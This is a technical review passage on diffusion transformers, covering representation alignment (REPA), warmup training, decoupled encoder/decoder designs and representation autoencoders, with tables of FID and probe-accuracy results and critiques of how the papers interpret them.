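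Using alignment at all matters much more than which block it is applied to. Even at block 16, alignment gives about three quarters of the improvement it gives at block 8. The best position may also reflect how many blocks come before and after it, rather than any existing specialisation. If the aligned block is too early, the network has few blocks in which to infer clean features from a noisy latent, and if it is too late, few blocks remain to turn those features into a velocity. This trade-off would make a middle position best even if every block could learn either task equally well.

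The sFID scores from the same experiment give little support to the idea that the later blocks improve detail. sFID applies the FID formula to earlier Inception features that still record position, so it is more sensitive than FID to local structure. Alignment at block 8 nearly halved FID but lowered sFID only from 5.29 to 5.09, which suggests that the objects became more realistic while local structure changed little. But sFID doesn't measure fine texture directly, so a better test would compare how much high-frequency detail each late block adds with and without alignment.

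### Warming up some blocks before the rest

Liu and colleagues add a warmup stage before ordinary training. The chosen blocks receive clean latents and learn to reproduce the encoder's features. The whole network then trains on noisy latents with both losses, while the weight of the alignment loss decays as

λ_n = c₀ exp(−n/τ),

where n is the training step, c₀ is the initial weight and τ sets the rate of decay. Liu and colleagues sometimes describe the warmup as initialising blocks with pretrained weights, but the blocks learn to imitate DINOv2's features and don't copy its weights.

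To find out which blocks benefit most, they moved the warmed-up window through SiT-B's 12 blocks and trained each version for 50,000 steps.

| Window | FID |
|---|---|
| 0–8 | 54.2 |
| 1–9 | 69.1 |
| 2–10 | 67.7 |
| 3–11 | 67.5 |
| 4–11 | 67.8 |
| REPA without warmup | 78.2 |

Liu and colleagues take this as support for their proposal. But if blocks gradually changed from semantic representation to generation with depth, FID should keep worsening as the window moves deeper. Instead, moving the window one block deeper raises FID by 14.9 points, and moving it further doesn't raise it again. The window at 3–11 has a slightly lower FID than the one at 1–9, even though it includes the network's last blocks, where they propose that generation happens.

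The results therefore show that including block 0 matters, but not that early blocks in general specialise in semantics. Block 0 may matter because leaving it out means that an untrained first block feeds the warmed-up ones, which would then receive a different kind of input from the one they learned to work on. This would happen with any window that left out block 0. The disruption might take a while to appear, because SiT blocks begin training with their output gates at zero, so an untrained block initially passes its input on unchanged. A clearer test would include block 0 in every version and vary only the other blocks.

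It is also unclear what the windows mean. The project page describes the experiment as initialising the listed layers. The revised paper gives the same scores but defines "Depth X–Y" as an alignment loss on the output of layer Y, with a projection head that receives features from layers X to Y. Under this definition, the loss would normally train every block up to Y, including block 0, so the untrained-block explanation would not apply. A gradual change in what the blocks do would still not easily explain the abrupt jump followed by a plateau.

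All the windows beat REPA, though that comparison is less well controlled. Rotary position embeddings, a different way of encoding each patch's position, alone lowered REPA's FID from 78.2 to 73.6. The released training commands for the warmup method turn them on, so they could account for part of its advantage over REPA.

### Five early blocks, but alignment at block 18

In SiT-XL, Liu and colleagues varied the number of warmed-up blocks and the "projection depth" separately. Projection depth appears to refer to a setting in the released code that selects the block whose output goes to the projection head. With that depth fixed at 8, warming up five blocks gave the best FID after 100,000 steps, at 13.4, compared with 13.8 for four blocks, 13.6 for six and 16.2 for twelve. The differences between four, five and six blocks are too small to mark a precise boundary, but warming up many more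 blocks clearly did worse.

They then kept five warmed-up blocks and moved the projection head.

| Projection depth | FID |
|---|---|
| 8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 12.9 |
| 12 | 12.5 |
| 14 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 12.3 |
| 18 | 12.1 |
| 20 | 12.6 |

The alignment loss works best at block 18 of 28, close to layer 20, where probe accuracy peaks in an ordinary SiT-XL. This is hard to reconcile with a reading part that occupies only the first five blocks. The loss at block 18 trains the first 18 blocks to produce semantic features, and the images improve as a result.

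It also differs from Yu and colleagues' finding that alignment works best around block 8. The warmup may have changed the best position, since the early blocks already had useful features when ordinary training began. The decaying weight may matter too, because the alignment loss constrains later blocks strongly only at the start. The number of blocks worth warming up and the best place for the alignment loss are different quantities, and neither directly measures the size of a reading part.

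### Which results are current

Liu and colleagues substantially revised their results after releasing the paper in April 2025. The original abstract reports training 40 times faster than REPA, and the project page still shows figures from that period. The current version reports a speed-up of up to 11.5 times. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training images.

| Result for SiT-XL | Original | Current |
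|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over REPA | 40 times | Up to 11.5 times |
| FID with guidance | 1.94 after 40 epochs | 1.41 after 350 epochs |
| FID without guidance, 50,000 steps | 8.5 | 25.0 |
| FID without guidance, 100,000 steps | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Warmed-up blocks | 4 | 5 |
| Projection depth | 14 | 18 |
| Initial alignment weight | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The original claim of 40 times probably came from comparing an FID of 6.0 after 100,000 steps with REPA's 5.9 after four million. The revised score of 12.1 does not support the claim. The revision also left some inconsistencies. The recommended settings in one table caption are still the original projection depth of 14 and weight of 4.0, although the best score in that table comes from a depth of 18 and a weight of 0.5.

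The step counts leave out the warmup, so the current score of 12.1 took 100,000 warmup steps as well as 100,000 ordinary ones. REPA scored 19.4 after 100,000 steps, 13.6 after 150,000 and 7.9 after 400,000, so it would reach 12.1 somewhere between 150,000 and 400,000 steps. The warmup method is therefore 1.5 to 4 times as fast at this stage if warmup steps don't count, and 0.75 to 2 times as fast if they count the same as ordinary ones. The real figure is in between, because warmup steps need less computation. Liu and colleagues suggest reusing one warmed-up checkpoint for several models, which would spread the warmup computation across them.

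### The best position in a U-Net

*U-REPA* finds that alignment works best in the middle stage of a U-Net. To find out why, the paper adds long skip connections to an ordinary SiT without shrinking the image in the middle. The best position for alignment then moves towards the middle of the network. In a version that does shrink the image, alignment works well only if the aligned layer is in the low-resolution stage.

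They attribute the shift to the skip connections. In a similar comparison on DiT-XL without alignment, skip connections lowered FID only from 20.05 to 19.86, while adding downsampling lowered it to 13.78. So adding skip connections can change where alignment works best without much affecting the quality of generated images.

The best position for alignment also differs somewhat from where probes find semantics. In several U-Nets, probe accuracy peaked after the bottleneck, partway along the expanding path. In SiT, too, probe accuracy peaks after the best position for REPA. These comparisons involve different networks, but they are another reason not to assume that semantic features are strongest where alignment works best.

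A U-Net also needs a modified loss. Its middle stage has fewer positions than DINOv2's output, so *U-REPA* passes the features through an MLP and then enlarges them to match. Even then, the average similarity to the encoder levelled off at about 0.60, compared with 0.63 for a SiT. The method therefore adds a looser penalty,

(sim(y_i, y_j) − sim(P(h_i), P(h_j)))²,

which compares how similar two features are to each other in the encoder and in the denoiser. The denoiser can satisfy this penalty without copying the encoder's features exactly. With both losses, the model reached an FID of 1.41 in about half as many epochs as REPA needed for 1.42.

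### Alignment without an external encoder

Methods that align a denoiser with itself show that alignment can help without outside knowledge. REPA could still help by giving the denoiser knowledge it lacks, because DINOv2 learned from a large collection of images.

*No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) uses a student and a teacher version of the same diffusion transformer. The student receives a noisier version of an image than the teacher does, and its features at an earlier layer are trained to match the teacher's features at a later layer. The early layers therefore learn features that would otherwise appear only in later layers and later in denoising. This training would have little benefit if the early layers already held the network's best semantic features, so the method fits the late probe peak in ordinary SiT models better than a reading part confined to the early layers.

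In *Dual-Path Condition Alignment for Diffusion Transformers* (ICLR 2026), Peng, Ye and colleagues add noise to the same image several times independently. They pass each noisy latent through a diffusion transformer with a separate encoder and decoder, and train the encoder outputs from the different copies to agree. This favors features that describe the image over features that depend on a particular draw of noise. The denoising loss discourages the encoder from achieving agreement by giving the same output for every input.

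Peng and colleagues started from the observation that REPA mainly helps early layers capture robust semantics. Their method reached an FID of 1.46 after 400 epochs, close to the best guided results with REPA, and trained its base model five times faster. However, their network has a separate encoder by design, so these results don't show that an ordinary transformer develops the same division.

### Object identity or spatial structure

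Calling the aligned blocks a reading part assumes that they gain a better representation of what the image shows. Yu and colleagues supported this assumption by finding that alignment to encoders with higher probe accuracy generally produced better denoisers. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters for Representation Alignment*, tested 27 encoders and found a much weaker relationship. The correlation between probe accuracy and FID had a magnitude of 0.26, so probe accuracy accounted for about 7% of the variation in FID.

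They compared this with several measures of spatial structure. One is the average cosine similarity between patches less than half the grid's height apart, minus the average for patches further apart. It is high when nearby patches have similar features and distant ones don't, whether or not those features identify the object. This measure had a correlation of 0.85 with FID, accounting for about 73% of the variation, and the other spatial measures correlated about as strongly.

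The table gives some of the results for SiT-XL.

| Encoder used for alignment | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 |
| DINOv2 | 70.7% | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 with summary token added to patches | 78.5% | 25.4 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | 21.0 |

PE-Spatial-B is a much smaller encoder derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for spatial tasks. It is far worse at identifying objects but is a much better alignment target. SAM2-S, which has a probe accuracy of only 24.1%, also gave better images than PE-Core-G. Even SIFT and HOG, which are hand-designed descriptions of local edges and gradients, improved on training without alignment, though they weren't among the best targets.

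In the fourth row, Singh and colleagues added half of DINOv2's summary token, a single vector describing the whole image, to every patch. This made the class easier to read but made unrelated patches more alike. For example, suppose an object patch and a background patch have perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, so their similarity is 0. Adding half of a third vector of length 1, perpendicular to both, to each patch raises their similarity to 0.2. Two identical object patches still have a similarity of 1, so the contrast between object and background falls from 1 to 0.8.

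Singh and colleagues used these findings to modify REPA. They subtract much of the average feature from the encoder's patches and rescale the result, which increases the contrast between patches. They also replace the projection MLP with a convolution, which better preserves spatial relationships. These changes sped up training with a range of encoders, model sizes and training methods.

Adding the summary token increases global information and reduces spatial contrast, while subtracting the average feature does the reverse. Both results show that spatial structure helps more than global information when increasing one reduces the other. They don't show that object identity is useless, because neither experiment changes global information while keeping spatial structure fixed. These models also receive the class label, which makes the encoder's information about object identity less useful.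 The label doesn't specify where the object is or which patches belong to it, which may be why spatial information helps more. Repeating the comparison in a model trained without labels would test this explanation.

The result limits how far early alignment can support the two-part proposal. Information about which patches belong together is useful for recognising an object, but it doesn't identify the object. If SIFT features can help early blocks, an improvement from alignment doesn't by itself show that those blocks specialise in semantics.

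### Semantic and image tokens in the same blocks

Liu and colleagues expected training to become easier when the network separates representation from generation. *Representation Entanglement for Generation* (2025) combines them more closely, yet it speeds up training too. It adds noise to an encoder's class token, which summarises the whole image, and feeds the noisy token into the denoiser along with the image latent. The network predicts the velocity of both, and training also includes an alignment loss.

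REPA uses the encoder's semantic features only as training targets. In this method, the sampler starts with noise for both the class token and the image and denoises them together, so the model generates its own summary to guide the image. The method reached comparable FID scores up to 23 times faster than REPA and 63 times faster than an ordinary SiT. Its features also matched the encoder's more closely across layers and noise levels.

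This helps explain why Singh and colleagues found that adding a summary token to every patch was harmful. Global information can help when it has its own token, where it doesn't make the patches more alike. It can also help a model that already receives the class label, perhaps because the encoder's summary also describes pose and setting.

ReDi, by Kouzelis, Karypidis and colleagues, also denoises semantic and image information together, and it improves both image quality and training speed. In both methods, the same network processes both kinds of information throughout sampling. A large gain therefore does not require separate blocks for the two tasks, although the network may still divide them internally.

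### What the gains say about ordinary denoisers

A benefit from aligning early blocks shows that the network can use better features there. If those blocks already produced such features in ordinary training, alignment would help less. The size of REPA's benefit is therefore some evidence that ordinary early blocks lack a good semantic representation, which agrees with the probes that found the peak in much later blocks of SiT-XL.

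After seven million steps of ordinary training, SiT-XL's probe performance still peaked in a late layer, and its FID was worse than the aligned model's after 400,000 steps. Ordinary training may lead to a different arrangement of representations across layers. Or it may be approaching the same early representation too slowly for these experiments to show it, in which case alignment speeds up a process that ordinary training would eventually complete.

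The best layer to align also varies with the training method and architecture. It was block 8 for REPA in SiT-L, block 18 after Liu and colleagues' warmup in SiT-XL, and the middle of the network once a SiT had skip connections. In Pan and colleagues' model, which receives a semantic latent as input, it was block 2. Each ordinary network could still have its own boundary between reading and generating, but we can't identify it from the best alignment position alone.

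Liu and colleagues' method comes closer to testing whether the supposed parts for semantic representation and generation can be trained independently, because it trains the early blocks before the rest of the network. But the second stage updates those blocks too, and their representation changes as they adapt to denoising. A stricter test would freeze the early blocks after the first stage and train only the later ones. If the model still generated good images, that would show that a part for semantic representation can be trained separately, although an ordinary denoiser might not contain one.

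Researchers could test whether alignment creates a division or strengthens an existing one by training four identical networks, three aligned at block 4, 8 or 16 and one without alignment, and applying the selective-damage test to every block in each. If the blocks where damage mainly affects semantics moved with the aligned block, alignment would be determining where the division falls. If they stayed in the same place in all four networks, that would be much better evidence that ordinary training produces the division by itself.

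## Networks built with a separate encoder and decoder

Alignment leaves the denoiser's architecture unchanged, so any division between semantic representation and generation must form during training. Engineers can also build in this division by giving the denoiser an encoder and a decoder with separate blocks. They can then test whether the division helps and examine what passes between the two parts.

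### The Decoupled Diffusion Transformer

Wang, Tian and colleagues, in *DDT*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR conference, split a diffusion transformer into a condition encoder and a velocity decoder. The encoder receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the class label y, and computes a vector for each patch:

s = E(z_t, t, y).

The decoder then predicts the velocity:

v = D(z_t, t, s).

The decoder receives both s and the noisy latent, as in the fair version of the handover test. Each of its blocks uses s to compute a scale, a shift and a gate for every patch. The decoder doesn't receive the class label, so it depends on the encoder for that information. The velocity loss trains both parts, and REPA's alignment loss also trains the encoder.

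In an image, low spatial frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that encoding semantics requires a network to suppress high frequencies, while predicting the output requires it to produce them. An ordinary transformer has to do both with the same blocks, which is the argument for separating the encoder from the decoder.

Noise does hide fine detail first. In photographs, signal power falls roughly as c/f² with frequency f, where c is a constant, whereas noise has equal power at all frequencies. The signal is therefore stronger than the noise only where

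(1 − t)² c/f² > t², or f < √c (1 − t)/t.

This limit is 0.25√c at t = 0.8, √c at t = 0.5 and 4√c at t = 0.2. Less noisy inputs show more of the picture, but each step must also restore a wider band of new frequencies.

To find out whether encoding or decoding holds transformers back, Wang, Tian and colleagues sampled from an ordinary SiT-XL in 5 to 12 steps and moved more of the steps to high noise. The images improved, and the researchers concluded that the weakness is in encoding low-frequency semantics. The result only weakly supports this conclusion, because every step runs the whole network, so extra steps at high noise add decoding as well as encoding. Adding steps there also makes each one smaller, which reduces numerical error regardless of which task is harder for the network.

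The conflict also doesn't have to arise in a latent model. With 2 × 2 patches and four channels, each token starts as 16 numbers, while the residual stream of SiT-XL has 1,152 dimensions. The network could carry the noisy latent through unchanged and still have plenty of room for semantics. The argument for a conflict is more plausible for pixel models, where a 16 × 16 patch in three colours holds 768 numbers.

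### How large the encoder should be

After 400,000 training steps, DDT-XL reached an FID of 6.62 without guidance, compared with 8.14 for an undivided transformer with the same alignment loss and other recent improvements. With guidance, DDT-XL reached 1.31 after 256 epochs and 1.26 after 400.

Yu and colleagues had reported an FID of 1.42 for REPA after 800 epochs, but their evaluation differed from DDT's. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, found that generating exactly 50 images per class, as the DDT evaluation did, lowers FID by about 0.1. REPA scored 1.29 when they evaluated it this way. DDT's advantage over REPA is therefore mostly in training time, with little difference in final quality.

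Wang, Tian and colleagues also varied the split while keeping the total number of blocks fixed.

| Model | Splits tested (encoder/decoder blocks) | Best split |
|---|---|---|
| DDT-B | 4/8, 6/6, 8/4, 10/2 | 8/4 |
| DDT-L | 10/14, 12/12, 16/8, 20/4 | 20/4 |

They chose 22/6 for DDT-XL by extending this trend. They attribute the advantage of larger encoders to the same supposed weakness in semantic encoding, which would make extra blocks most useful in the encoder. The best decoder had four blocks at both sizes, so one could also say that generating from s and the noisy latent takes a roughly fixed number of blocks, while inferring content from noise benefits from more. However, 20/4 was the most uneven split they tried for DDT-L, so an even larger encoder may be better.

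A test of different decoders gives better evidence that the encoder and decoder do different work. Replacing attention in DDT-B's decoder with 3 × 3 convolutions raised FID from 16.32 to 16.96, while replacing it with an MLP raised FID to 24.13. The decoder evidently needs some local context, but it can get nearly all the information it needs from distant patches through the encoder.

### Reusing the encoder's output

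Because s changes slowly during sampling, the sampler can run the encoder occasionally and the decoder at every step. The table shows how much quality drops for DDT-XL with guidance.

| Encoder runs | Sampling speed | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1.0× | 1.31 |
| Every 2nd step | 1.6× | 1.31 |
| Every 4th step | 2.3× | 1.34 |
| Every 5th step | 2.6× | 1.36 |
| About every 8th step | 3.0× | 1.42 |

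Wang, Tian and colleagues reduce the loss slightly by spacing the encoder runs unevenly. Their algorithm compares the values of s from different steps and chooses the steps at which to run the encoder so that each stored value is as close as possible to the values it replaces. This lowers the FID in the last row to 1.40.

This is a limited form of replacement, as it is with a U-Net's contracting path, because eight of 250 evenly spaced steps cover only about 3% of the noise range.

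The values of s at pure noise and at the clean end have a cosine similarity above 0.8. This similarity must come mainly from the class label, which the encoder receives at every step, and from features that all images share, because the encoder cannot identify a particular training image from a latent of pure noise.

### Where reading ends inside the encoder

In *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, Ji and colleagues trained DDT without alignment, so its encoder learned its representation only from the denoising task. A larger encoder made the class easier to read from that representation. At t = 0.1, a nearest-neighbour probe on the best block reached 31.1% accuracy with 20 encoder blocks and four decoder blocks, compared with 21.8% with 12 of each.

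However, it didn't improve the images. The 12/12 network had an FID of 8.82 and the 20/4 network 8.98, whereas Wang, Tian and colleagues had found 20/4 much better. The experiments differ in optimiser and batch size as well as alignment, so the cause is uncertain. Deep encoders may help generation mainly when they are also trained to match DINOv2.

Ji and colleagues then removed the residual connections from the encoder. Each block receives only the previous block's output, with no running sum to carry earlier features forward. To keep detail available, they summed the patch embeddings and the outputs of all the encoder blocks and passed the result to the decoder. They also changed how the weights are initialised, because attention trains poorly without residual connections. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

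| Network | Encoder/decoder blocks | Best encoder block | Accuracy at best block | Accuracy at encoder output | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDT-L | 20/4 | 15 | 59.6% | 51.8% | 8.98 |
| DDT-L, residual-free | 12/12 | 8 | 60.9% | 59.7% | 7.68 |
| DDT-XL | 22/6 | 17 | 61.8% | 57.1% | 7.27 |
| DDT-XL, residual-free | 14/14 | 9 | 62.4% | 61.3% | 6.81 |

Even in a dedicated encoder, a linear probe predicts the class most accurately well before the last block. In DDT-L, probe accuracy falls by 7.8 points over the last five encoder blocks. The velocity loss trains the encoder to produce output that helps the decoder, whether or not a linear probe can recover the class from it. The last encoder blocks are probably already computing features for generation, so the semantic stage ends before the designed boundary between encoder and decoder.

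Without residual connections, accuracy falls by only 1.2 points between the best block and the encoder output, so the class remains readable after the network adds the detail the decoder needs. The small drop doesn't show that the last block is still highly semantic, because the encoder output is a sum that includes the best block's features.

The encoder seems to retain detail even though the decoder receives the noisy latent directly. In one variant, Ji and colleagues passed only the last encoder block's output to the decoder and removed the gates that scale each block's output. FID rose from 7.68 to 8.34, and visualisations suggested that the encoder was preserving detail alongside more abstract features. The decoder apparently benefits from detail that the encoder has already processed.

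The new initialisation and a similar way of combining block outputs don't explain the improvement by themselves. Adding both to an ordinary DDT-L with a 20/4 split worsened FID from 8.98 to 10.90, although probe accuracy rose slightly. Removing the residual connections also helped with spatial tasks. A method for finding the main object without labels succeeded on 58.4% of images in one dataset, up from 42.5%.

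### Separate processing for patches and pixels

There is a practical reason to divide the work within a model that denoises pixels. Attention over every pixel takes an enormous amount of computation, but using large patches makes detail harder to model. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that have multiple branches or treat frequencies separately as ways to handle both global structure and texture.

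*DeCo* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer on 16 × 16 patches, followed by a small decoder that works on individual pixels. The decoder has only 8.5 million parameters and no attention. It receives the full noisy image, and the transformer's output sets the scale, shift and gate at each position. With guidance and 800 epochs of training, the model reached an FID of 1.62.

To check the division, Ma and colleagues measured the energy at each frequency in the transformer's output. The output had much less high-frequency energy than that of an undivided baseline, although the final velocity kept its detail. This supports a division by frequency, which differs from a division between semantics and detail. A clear sky is low-frequency but gives little information about the subject, and fine texture may distinguish two breeds of dog.

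Shorter training runs without guidance show where the improvement comes from.

| Model | FID |
|---|---|
| Undivided baseline, with REPA | 61.10 |
| Undivided, predicting the clean image, with REPA | 39.06 |
| DeCo with REPA, without its extra frequency loss | 34.12 |
| DeCo, complete | 31.35 |
| DeCo, complete, but with 16 × 16 decoder patches | 55.59 |
| DeCo without REPA | 67.55 |

Predicting the clean image without dividing the network gives about four fifths of the improvement from the baseline to the third row. The pixel decoder also loses most of its benefit if it works on large patches, even though the network still has two parts. Direct access to individual pixels therefore seems to matter more than separation itself. Ma and colleagues don't give an undivided baseline without REPA, so we can't tell from the last row how much the architecture helps without alignment.

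*PixelDiT* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar network with 26 patch-level blocks and four pixel-level blocks. The pixel-level blocks use attention, and they temporarily compress each patch into one token to keep the computation manageable. After 80 epochs, an undivided transformer with modern components had an FID of 8.53. Adding the pixel-level blocks lowered it to 3.50, and computing a separate scale and shift for every pixel lowered it further to 2.36. Training this last version for 320 epochs lowered its FID to 1.61.

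Removing attention from the pixel-level blocks raised the 80-epoch score only from 2.36 to 2.56. As in DDT, most long-range processing can happen before the decoder. In the text-to-image version, only the patch-level blocks receive the prompt, and Yu, Xiong and colleagues found that the output of these blocks was enough to convey it to the pixels. The pixel-level blocks therefore take guidance from a learned representation and detail from the noisy image, much as in the two-part proposal.

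*DuSPiT* (2026) instead runs a compact branch for global reasoning in parallel with a larger branch for appearance, which improves fine textures. A network can therefore separate the two kinds of work without doing them in sequence.

### Freezing one part and training the other

In *UniDDT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained reading part while training the generating part, unlike Liu and colleagues. Their model describes and generates images. An image encoder turns the noisy latent into features, a language model combines them with the prompt, and a diffusion decoder predicts the velocity from the resulting image features and the noisy latent.

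Wang, Li and colleagues first train the encoder, copying most of its initial weights from a pretrained image encoder. It learns to reproduce the pretrained encoder's features from noisy inputs. They then freeze the encoder and the language model, and train the decoder and a small connecting layer. The decoder receives no text directly, so information about the prompt has to reach it through the image features.

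After this stage, the model scored 0.52 on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, colours, numbers and positions. Training all the parts together raised the score to 0.60, and further training of the decoder alone raised it to 0.72. Fine-tuning on images generated by another model raised it to 0.87.

A decoder can learn to generate images with a frozen encoder, although the two work better after joint training. It is less clear how much of the recognition the frozen encoder does, because the decoder has 20 layers of its own and receives the noisy latent, so it could recognise some content itself.

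The same encoder also supports image understanding. With clean images as input, the largest language-model version scored 76.5 on SEED-Bench, a set of questions about pictures, compared with 74.6 for the best of the other unified models listed. Joint training improved generation much more when the model also learned to describe images than when it learned only to generate them. But training the encoder mostly on very noisy images damaged understanding, particularly the ability to read text in pictures, so a shared encoder has to learn to handle noise without losing small details.

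*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) tests a different replacement, motivated by the concern that REPA puts semantic features into early layers without ensuring that later layers can use them. The later layers receive features from the pretrained image encoder during training and the projection head's estimate of those features during sampling. The model trained 25 times faster than REPA, so later layers can evidently use an estimated representation in place of the one they learned from.

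### Starting with semantic latents

Representation autoencoders move much of the semantic work outside the denoiser. Zheng and colleagues replace the usual autoencoder's encoder with a frozen DINOv2 and train a new decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The diffusion model then learns to generate these features. A linear probe on the clean latents reaches 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 8.0% for latents from an ordinary autoencoder.

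The denoiser no longer has to turn an encoding of local appearance into semantic features, but it still has to infer those features from a noisy input. Its target is a semantic representation, so inferring the content and generating the output are largely the same task. A boundary between the two inside the denoiser may therefore be less meaningful here.

The clearer separation is between the denoiser and the decoder that renders pixels. Zheng and colleagues replaced that decoder with one that produces 512 × 512 images, without retraining the denoiser, and reached an FID of 1.61, compared with 1.13 for a model trained directly at that resolution. However, the latents also seem to retain a lot of non-semantic detail, since images reconstructed from DINOv2 features have an FID of 0.49, better than the ordinary autoencoder's 0.62. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026)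 describes related methods, including one that adapts pretrained features with a single layer.

These latents have 768 numbers per token, which is a problem for narrow networks. The noise in a token with n numbers spans all n dimensions, so a network of width d < n can't predict all of it. For a single training image, Zheng and colleagues derive a minimum average loss of (n − d)/n. With d = 384 and n = 768, this minimum is 0.5. They measured a loss of 0.52, and doubling the network's depth hardly reduced it.

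They therefore gave DiT-XL a decoder modelled on DDT's, with two layers of width 2,048. The table shows FID without guidance after 80 epochs.

| Denoiser's input | Numbers per token | DiT-XL | DiT-XL with wide decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latents | 16 | 7.13 | 11.70 |
| Pixels | 768 | 51.09 | 30.56 |
| DINOv2 features | 768 | 4.28 | 2.16 |

The decoder improved results with both high-dimensional inputs but worsened them with ordinary latents. This suggests that it helps mainly because it is wide and has direct access to the noisy input, so the backbone doesn't have to carry as many numbers. DiT-XL is wide enough to carry 768 numbers per token, but that leaves only 384 of its 1,152 dimensions for everything else. If the decoder helped mainly by separating semantics from detail, we would expect it to help with ordinary latents too.

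Tong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, tested this explanation in larger models. The wide decoder raised the GenEval score by 11.2 points out of 100 for a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone. The advantage largely disappeared at 2.4 billion parameters, where the backbone was already much wider than the latent. Tong and colleagues conclude that the wide decoder compensates for limited capacity and isn't a fundamental requirement.

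### Imposing a division and finding one

Networks built with a separate encoder and decoder show only that engineers can impose this division and still get good images, often with less training. DDT's encoder can't replace its decoder because the encoder doesn't output the velocity prediction directly. An ordinary transformer has no such restriction at any depth.

The benefit of imposing a division is only weak evidence about whether an ordinary network divides the work on its own. In Ji and colleagues' experiments without alignment, the undivided DiT-L had an FID of 9.34, compared with 8.98 for DDT-L. We would expect a small gain if the ordinary network already divided the work in a similar way, but also if the division made little difference to generation.

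The class was easiest to read with a probe at layer 20 in Yu and colleagues' ordinary SiT-XL, at block 17 in DDT-XL and at block 9 in the residual-free version, although all three networks have 28 blocks. The SiT-XL was trained differently, but Ji and colleagues trained both DDT models on the same images for the same number of epochs. Changing the connections and the split between encoder and decoder can therefore move the depth at which reading ends by eight blocks, so the denoising task doesn't fix that depth.

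## How the division changes during training

A denoiser starts with random weights, so any division between reading and generating has to develop during training. One part might form before the other, and the boundary between them might settle at one depth or keep moving. Probes and damage experiments on finished networks can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Three phases in a toy model

Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, followed small U-Nets through training on 32 × 32 grey images. Each image had one blurred spot, called a Gaussian bump, and the network received the spot's x and y position as a label. The researchers reduced one layer's activations to three dimensions to see how the network arranged the images, and found three phases.

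| Phase | Arrangement of the activations | Generation errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | No structure | No bump, one bump in the wrong place, or several in wrong places |
| B | Roughly a two-dimensional sheet, with positions out of order | Mostly one bump in the wrong place, closer to the right place as training continues |
| C | A two-dimensional sheet ordered by position | The bump appears where it should |

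In phase B, the network can already draw a single bump while its internal map of positions is still disordered. Rendering develops before semantics here, the reverse of the order suggested by "first represent, then generate". But the network receives the position from the label, so the experiment shows how it organises information it was given, which may differ from how it learns to extract information from a noisy image.

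The study also tested whether the network learns x and y separately. With 32 positions along each axis, a network that treated the axes as independent could learn from about 64 examples, while one that treated every combination as new would need about 1,024. Liang, Fiete and Liu gave some networks much finer steps in x than in y, expecting x to be learned at a different rate. Instead, the quality of the two representations stayed closely linked, and the generated bumps were generally more accurate in y, the direction with less data. Liang and colleagues suggest that the network learned the two features together.

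This shows that a denoiser may fail to separate two features that are independent in its data. It doesn't show that reading and generating are coupled, because both features are semantic. Changing the training data can help with the separation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) added horizontal and vertical stripes to a similar set of bumps, which encourages a network to treat the two axes separately. Networks trained on the mixture extrapolated better to positions outside their training data.

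### Longer training and larger models

Longer training and larger models both raise SiT's alignment score with DINOv2. Yu and colleagues also found that probe accuracy and FID improved together during training. In ordinary training, the model therefore doesn't seem to finish learning semantics before it learns to generate.

These results track the strength of the semantic features, not the layer where they are easiest to read. The peak at layer 20 comes from SiT-XL after seven million steps, so it can't show whether the peak was at a different layer earlier in training. The peak also can't be at layer 20 in every size of model, since SiT-B has only 12 blocks.

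### A fall and a recovery after warmup

Representation quality changes differently when training starts with a warmup. Liu and colleagues found that alignment between SiT-XL and DINOv2 fell and then recovered over 500,000 steps of ordinary training after the warmup. They attribute the fall to the warmed-up features adapting to denoising. The switch from clean latents in the warmup to noisy ones in ordinary training probably also contributes.

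The weight of the alignment loss decays exponentially during this stage, to 37% of its initial value after τ steps and 5% after 3τ. Liu and colleagues intend this to give strong semantic guidance early and shift the focus of training to generation later. The recovery therefore happened while the weight of the alignment loss was falling. Denoising itself may eventually lead to features like DINOv2's, which would fit the rising score in ordinary SiT models, or the remaining alignment loss may have been enough to restore them. A run with no alignment loss after the warmup would separate these explanations.

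The initial weight also affects FID, which after 100,000 steps was 16.6 with a weight of 0.1, 12.1 with 0.5 and 13.4 with 6.0. So a network that learned semantic features in the warmup still benefits from a fair amount of further alignment. If the early blocks formed a finished reading part, we would expect neither this benefit nor the initial fall.

### When alignment and denoising conflict

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, argue that alignment helps early in training and becomes a hindrance later. They measured the conflict with the cosine

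ρ = ⟨g, a⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖a‖),

where g is the gradient of the denoising loss and a is the gradient of the alignment loss, both with respect to the weights of block 8 in SiT-XL. Training moves the weights against these gradients. For a small step of size η, following the alignment gradient changes the denoising loss by about −η‖g‖‖a‖ρ. If ρ is 0.07, an alignment step lowers the denoising loss by 7% as much as an equally long denoising step would. If ρ is −0.49, it raises the loss by 49% as much.

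Wang, Zhao and colleagues describe three stages at low noise: agreement until about 200,000 training steps, near independence until 400,000, and conflict after that. Their measurements, from 960 images, fit these stages imperfectly.

| Training steps | t = 0.02 | t = 0.06 | t = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.069 |
| 200,000 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| 400,000 | −0.124 | −0.113 | 0.013 |
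| 600,000 | −0.119 | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| 4 million | −0.207 | −0.193 | −0.494 |

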